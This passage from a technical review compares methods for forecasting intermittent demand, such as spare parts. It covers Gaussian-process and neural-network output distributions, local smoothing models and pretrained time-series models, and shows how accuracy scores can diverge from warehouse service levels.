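That earlier test, from 2025, introduced two models built on a Gaussian process, a statistical method that treats the level of demand as an unknown smooth curve and estimates the uncertainty in that curve. One model combines the curve with a negative binomial distribution and the other, TweedieGP, with a Tweedie distribution. Each model uses a single curve and keeps its other parameters fixed for the product, so the chance of a sale and the size of orders move together.

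Damato and colleagues evaluated the probability of demand separately using the Brier score, the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if demand occurred, 0 if not). The table compares the single-curve models with iETS and the historical quantiles on about 40,000 series.

| Dataset | Brier, historical | Brier, iETS | Brier, negative binomial curve | 99% loss, historical | 99% loss, negative binomial curve | 99% loss, TweedieGP |
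|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| OnlineRetail | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 3.02 | 3.22 | 2.98 |
| Auto | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.32 | 2.45 | 2.56 |
| Carparts | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.86 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| RAF | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2.12 | 2.21 | 2.09 |

iETS chooses among several models of occurrence for each product, yet its Brier scores match those of the single negative binomial curve to two decimals on every dataset. Both improve on the static distribution on M5, where 1,941 days of history leave plenty of time for the chance of a sale to change. The gain there came from updating the probability, and estimating it separately added nothing that the score could detect. On the RAF parts even updating did not help.

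The shape of the distribution mattered more, especially at high quantiles. When Damato and colleagues trained TweedieGP with the simplified Tweedie formula, which has a shorter upper tail, the loss on M5 rose by 18% at the 99% quantile but by less than 1% at the median.

They also checked coverage, the share of periods in which demand stays at or below a forecast quantile. Demand is never negative, so coverage cannot fall below the share of periods without demand. If a part sells in one month out of ten, its 80% quantile is zero, but the coverage of that quantile is 90%. The recommended stock is already zero, so the extra ten points are not a sign of too much stock. Only the highest quantiles of such parts can show whether a model is well calibrated.

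### Three outputs for the same neural network

The January 2026 study is also a more direct test of separation, because Damato and colleagues gave the same networks three different output distributions. The negative binomial has two parameters, so once it matches the mean and the share of zeros, it has none left to adjust for large orders. The hurdle-shifted negative binomial and the Tweedie each have three parameters.

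They trained every combination ten times, because a network's accuracy depends partly on its random starting values. The next table shows how the scaled loss at the 99% quantile changed, relative to the negative binomial output, in two small networks, TiDE and DLinear. Negative numbers are improvements. TiDE is an encoder and decoder made of simple feed-forward layers, and DLinear splits the history into a trend and a remainder and applies a linear formula to each.

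| Network and output | M5 | Online retailer | Auto | Carparts | RAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiDE, hurdle | −0.09 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| TiDE, Tweedie | −0.13 | −0.97 | −0.23 | −0.24 | −0.23 |
| DLinear, hurdle | −0.09 | +0.92 | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| DLinear, Tweedie | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.19 |

The Tweedie output improved the loss in all ten cases and the hurdle output in six. Some of these changes are small enough to be chance, but the contrast between the two outputs is fairly clear. It suggests that a separate probability of zero is not the main advantage, since the hurdle output would then have helped at least as reliably. At lower quantiles the three outputs differed little on most datasets. One exception was TiDE on Auto, where the hurdle output cut the 90% loss by 0.25, even though Auto has the fewest zeros of the five datasets.

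TiDE was the best network overall. It beat the local models on every measure on M5 and at every quantile on Carparts. But on the RAF parts, plain historical quantiles had the best RMSSE and the best scores at the 80% and 90% levels. Larger networks such as DeepAR and PatchTST were usually less accurate, and most also took longer to run. Boosted trees with a full predictive distribution varied widely between training runs, even though they were the only global model the study tuned.

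These tests score each future period separately. They measure how well a model predicts the range of possible demand next month, but not how well it predicts total demand over a three-month lead time. That total also depends on whether orders cluster or alternate.

### Eleven methods in one package

In September 2026, Damato and colleagues returned to local models and ran the eleven methods in their software package fable.intermittent on four datasets: the Auto and RAF parts, daily sales of 118 pasta products, and 280 series from M5. The table covers six of the methods, three of which smooth their parameters over time. Of these three, the hurdle-shifted Poisson model uses separate recursions for occurrence and size, the negative binomial model uses a single recursion for the mean, and TWEES uses two recursions and a Tweedie distribution. The quantile scores here are on a different scale from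 the losses above.

| Method | RMSSE, RAF | RMSSE, M5 sample | 97.5% score, Auto | 97.5% score, pasta | 97.5% score, RAF | 97.5% score, M5 sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical quantiles | 0.703 | 0.899 | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.400 | 0.276 |
| Fitted static distribution | 0.703 | 0.899 | 0.123 | 0.141 | 0.398 | 0.284 |
| Willemain's bootstrap | 0.722 | 0.907 | **0.117** | 0.153 | 0.415 | 0.271 |
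| Hurdle-shifted Poisson | 0.703 | 0.837 | 0.150 | 0.161 | **0.396** | 0.254 |
| Negative binomial | 0.704 | 0.835 | **0.117** | **0.135** | 0.407 | 0.264 |
| TWEES | **0.702** | **0.830** | **0.117** | 0.136 | 0.406 | **0.239** |

Static distributions had the best RMSSE on the short Auto series and came within 0.001 of the best on the very sparse RAF parts. On Auto, a fitted distribution scored 16% better than the raw historical quantiles at the 97.5% level because it can go beyond the largest past order, which is also why iETS did well there. On the M5 sample, which has more than five years of daily sales, the smoothing models clearly beat both static ones.

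Damato and colleagues judge TWEES and the negative binomial model the most consistent because both almost always finished in the top five. Of the two, only TWEES separates occurrence from total demand, yet their scores at the 97.5% level were within 1% of each other on three datasets. On the M5 sample, TWEES scored 9% better. The hurdle-shifted Poisson model also separates the two parts, but its 97.5% score was the worst of all eleven methods on the Auto dataset and the second worst on the pasta dataset. Its authors attribute this to the size part learning from only a few orders and to the Poisson distribution making large orders too rare.

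On the RAF parts, where 90% of months had no demand, seven of the eleven methods had the same score at the 50% quantile, 0.316. Their models have little in common, but they all forecast zero because zero is the median for any part that sells in fewer than half of all months. A program that always forecast zero would have scored the same or nearly the same. At the 99.5% quantile, the same seven methods scored between 0.209 and 0.241.

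Two of the eleven methods stood out on the median, with scores of 0.536 and 0.549, because they use a Gaussian distribution. A Gaussian's median equals its mean, so these methods forecast a small positive number every month. One of them still tied for second place on RMSSE. A company that judged the methods by the median would reject that one for a fault that doesn't affect its mean, and would learn nothing about how the other methods handle large orders.

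### Why the most accurate methods filled the fewest orders

A good quantile score does not guarantee that a warehouse runs well. *Accuracy Is Not Service* examined warehouse performance using records from a company that supplies spare parts under contract and has to deliver complete orders. If an order lists five parts and each is in stock 90% of the time, independently of the others, the company can complete it only 59% of the time.

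The benchmark gave 38 forecasting methods 69 months of demand history and then replayed 20,330 real orders for 41 groups of equipment. About 70% of the monthly values were zero. New stock took six months to arrive and the company reviewed its stock monthly, so every method set its target for each part over seven months, by the same formula:

target stock = 7μ + zσ√7

Here μ is the average monthly forecast, σ is the method's estimate of how much demand varies, and z is a safety factor that was the same for all methods. With a policy target of 80%, z is 0.84. In the running example, the formula gives a stock target of 6.5 units if the forecast is the model's mean of 0.6, and 2.3 units if it is the model's median of zero.

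The accuracy ranking in the next table uses the absolute error of the six-month total. The last column compares each method's stock with that of the last-value method.

| Method | Accuracy rank | Orders completed | Relative stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 1 | 56% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt (small) | 3 | 57% | 0.54 |
| TimesFM | 8 | 54% | 0.37 |
| Last value | 11 | 63% | 1.00 |
| TSB | 15 | 79% | 1.22 |
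| Moirai | 34 | 72% | 1.38 |
| Croston | 35 | 86% | 1.42 |
| ADIDA | 37 | 91% | 1.49 |

Across all 38 methods, the correlation between accuracy rank and service rank was −0.555, so methods with lower errors tended to result in fewer completed orders. The main cause is the direction of their errors, because higher forecasts lead to more stock, which allows more orders to be completed. In a sample of 500 parts, Croston's forecasts for a year exceeded actual demand by an average of 8.9 units per part, while TimesFM's fell short by 8.3.

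The result is weaker evidence about accuracy in general than the paper's title suggests, because low forecasts score well on absolute error when demand is sparse. The benchmark's scaling strengthened this effect. It divided each method's error by the error of a three-month average, but used the raw error in units where that average was exactly right. If a part has no orders in the last three months or the next six, a forecast of zero scores 0 and a forecast of one unit a month scores 6. When the benchmark applied the same score to RAF parts, the last-value method, which forecasts zero after any month without demand, ranked 6th and Croston's method ranked 31st. A ranking by squared error or by total bias might have agreed much better with service.

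The methods also led to very different stock levels. When the researchers gave each method the safety factor that minimized its costs, the correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. Some correlation remained because some methods could not reach high service at any safety factor tested. TimesFM and the weighted moving average never completed more than 63% of orders, while the methods that forecast too high reached 97% or 98%.

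To isolate the effect of the forecast level, the researchers multiplied all of TimesFM's forecasts by a constant and measured the share of months with demand in which the stock covered all of that demand.

| TimesFM's forecasts multiplied by | Scaled absolute error | Demand months fully served | Stock value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | **0.859** | 58.5% | – |
| 1 | 0.945 | 63.6% | 1.00 |
| 1.39 (about the right total) | – | 67.7% | 1.76 |

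Cutting every forecast by a quarter improved the accuracy score but worsened service. Forecasts that got total demand about right raised service by four points but also raised stock by 76%, so a company would have to decide whether the extra service was worth the cost of the extra stock.

The benchmark gives two-part methods some support, but not because they separate occurrence from size. Six methods reached an illustrative target of completing at least 80% of orders for at least 80% of the equipment groups. They included Croston's method and SBA, but also ADIDA and ordinary exponential smoothing, which don't separate occurrence from size. TSB held less stock and missed the target. With nearly equal stock, SBA completed 85% of orders and the pretrained model Moirai 72%, so SBA distributed its stock better among the parts. Croston's method doesn't lower its forecasts between orders, so some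 of its stock is probably for parts that nobody will order again.

The reversal also depends on how sparse demand is. With service measured for individual parts, the correlation was −0.58 for the company's parts, −0.17 for a sample of RAF parts, and +0.36 for monthly M5 sales, which had few zeros in the test year.

### Pretrained models on sparse demand

Tests on public data can overstate the accuracy of pretrained models such as Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai, because the models may have been trained on the test series. Ebrahim and El-Kotory cite a survey of 401 datasets used to evaluate such models, of which only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. The spare-parts company's records are a fairer test because they are confidential. On those records, the two Chronos-Bolt models ranked second and third in accuracy, behind a weighted moving average, and Moirai ranked 34th.

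For stock planning, which quantiles a model returns can matter more than how accurate it is. TimesFM-3 returns nine, from 10% to 90%, so a dealer who needs the 95% or 99% quantile has to get it elsewhere. For a part that sells in at most one month out of ten, all nine are zero if the model is right, so they give no information about how large an order might be. Even for Ebrahim and El-Kotory's simulated product, which sells in three months out of ten, only the 80% and 90% quantiles should be positive.

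*Accuracy Is Not Service* traced another problem to input scaling in Chronos-2, a newer model in the Chronos family. The model subtracts each series' mean and divides by its standard deviation. When most months have no demand, the mean is far below the size of a normal order. The typical part in the benchmark averaged 0.47 units over all months but 2.10 in months with demand. The researchers instead computed both statistics from only the months with demand, without retraining the model.

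They also built a hurdle version, which took the probability of demand from each part's full history and the order size from the modified Chronos-2. The table shows the results for 4,558 parts at a 90% policy target.

| Version of Chronos-2 | Scaled absolute error | Average six-month forecast | Demand months fully served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | **0.834** | 6.5 | 77.8% |
| Statistics from demand months | 0.955 | 8.9 | **92.4%** |
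| Hurdle, average forecast | 0.926 | 5.4 | 79.1% |
| Hurdle, 90% quantile of order size | 2.198 | 18.2 | 88.1% |

Changing the statistics removed almost all of the model's downward bias and raised service by nearly 15 points. The share of complete orders rose less, from 54% to 63%, which only matched the last-value method. The hurdle model, which separates occurrence from size, did worse on both measures. Even with stock set from its full distribution, it needed about 1.6 times as much stock as the version with the changed statistics to serve 85% of demand months, partly because low quantiles gave many rarely ordered parts no stock. This is only one hurdle model, and its average forecast was even further below demand than the original model's, so a better-calibrated one might do better.

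The networks contain some information about when demand will occur. Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *When, Not How Much*, tested twelve pretrained models on daily purchases, store sales and web traffic, and on hourly taxi pickups. They used each model to rank the next 64 days or hours by how likely they were to have any activity, and scored the ranking from 0 (no better than random) to 1 (perfect). Rankings based on the models' ordinary point forecasts beat simple references, such as a seasonal average, by at most 0.031.

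Seven of the twelve report a median, which cannot rank days that each have less than a 50% chance of a sale. On every dataset except purchases, those medians stayed close to zero throughout the test period in 11% to 54% of tests, although every test period contained some activity. Averaging a model's quantiles instead of reporting the median raised the largest gain from 0.031 to 0.057.

Schoess and von Wangenheim then trained a small linear classifier to predict activity from the internal numbers of six of the models, leaving the models unchanged. It ranked periods by likelihood of activity better than the model's own point forecast did in 29 of 30 comparisons. On three of the five datasets, the best classifiers narrowly beat LightGBM trained directly on past activity, but LightGBM was ahead on the other two. Adding an occurrence output could therefore make pretrained models more useful for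 products whose sales follow the calendar.

But even the best rankings were far from perfect. On M5 the best classifier scored about 0.08, and on individual customers' Amazon purchases no method reached 0.014. Spare parts probably offer even less to learn. *Accuracy Is Not Service* looked for yearly patterns with four tests and found them in at most 5.3% of the company's parts and 2.4% of the RAF parts.
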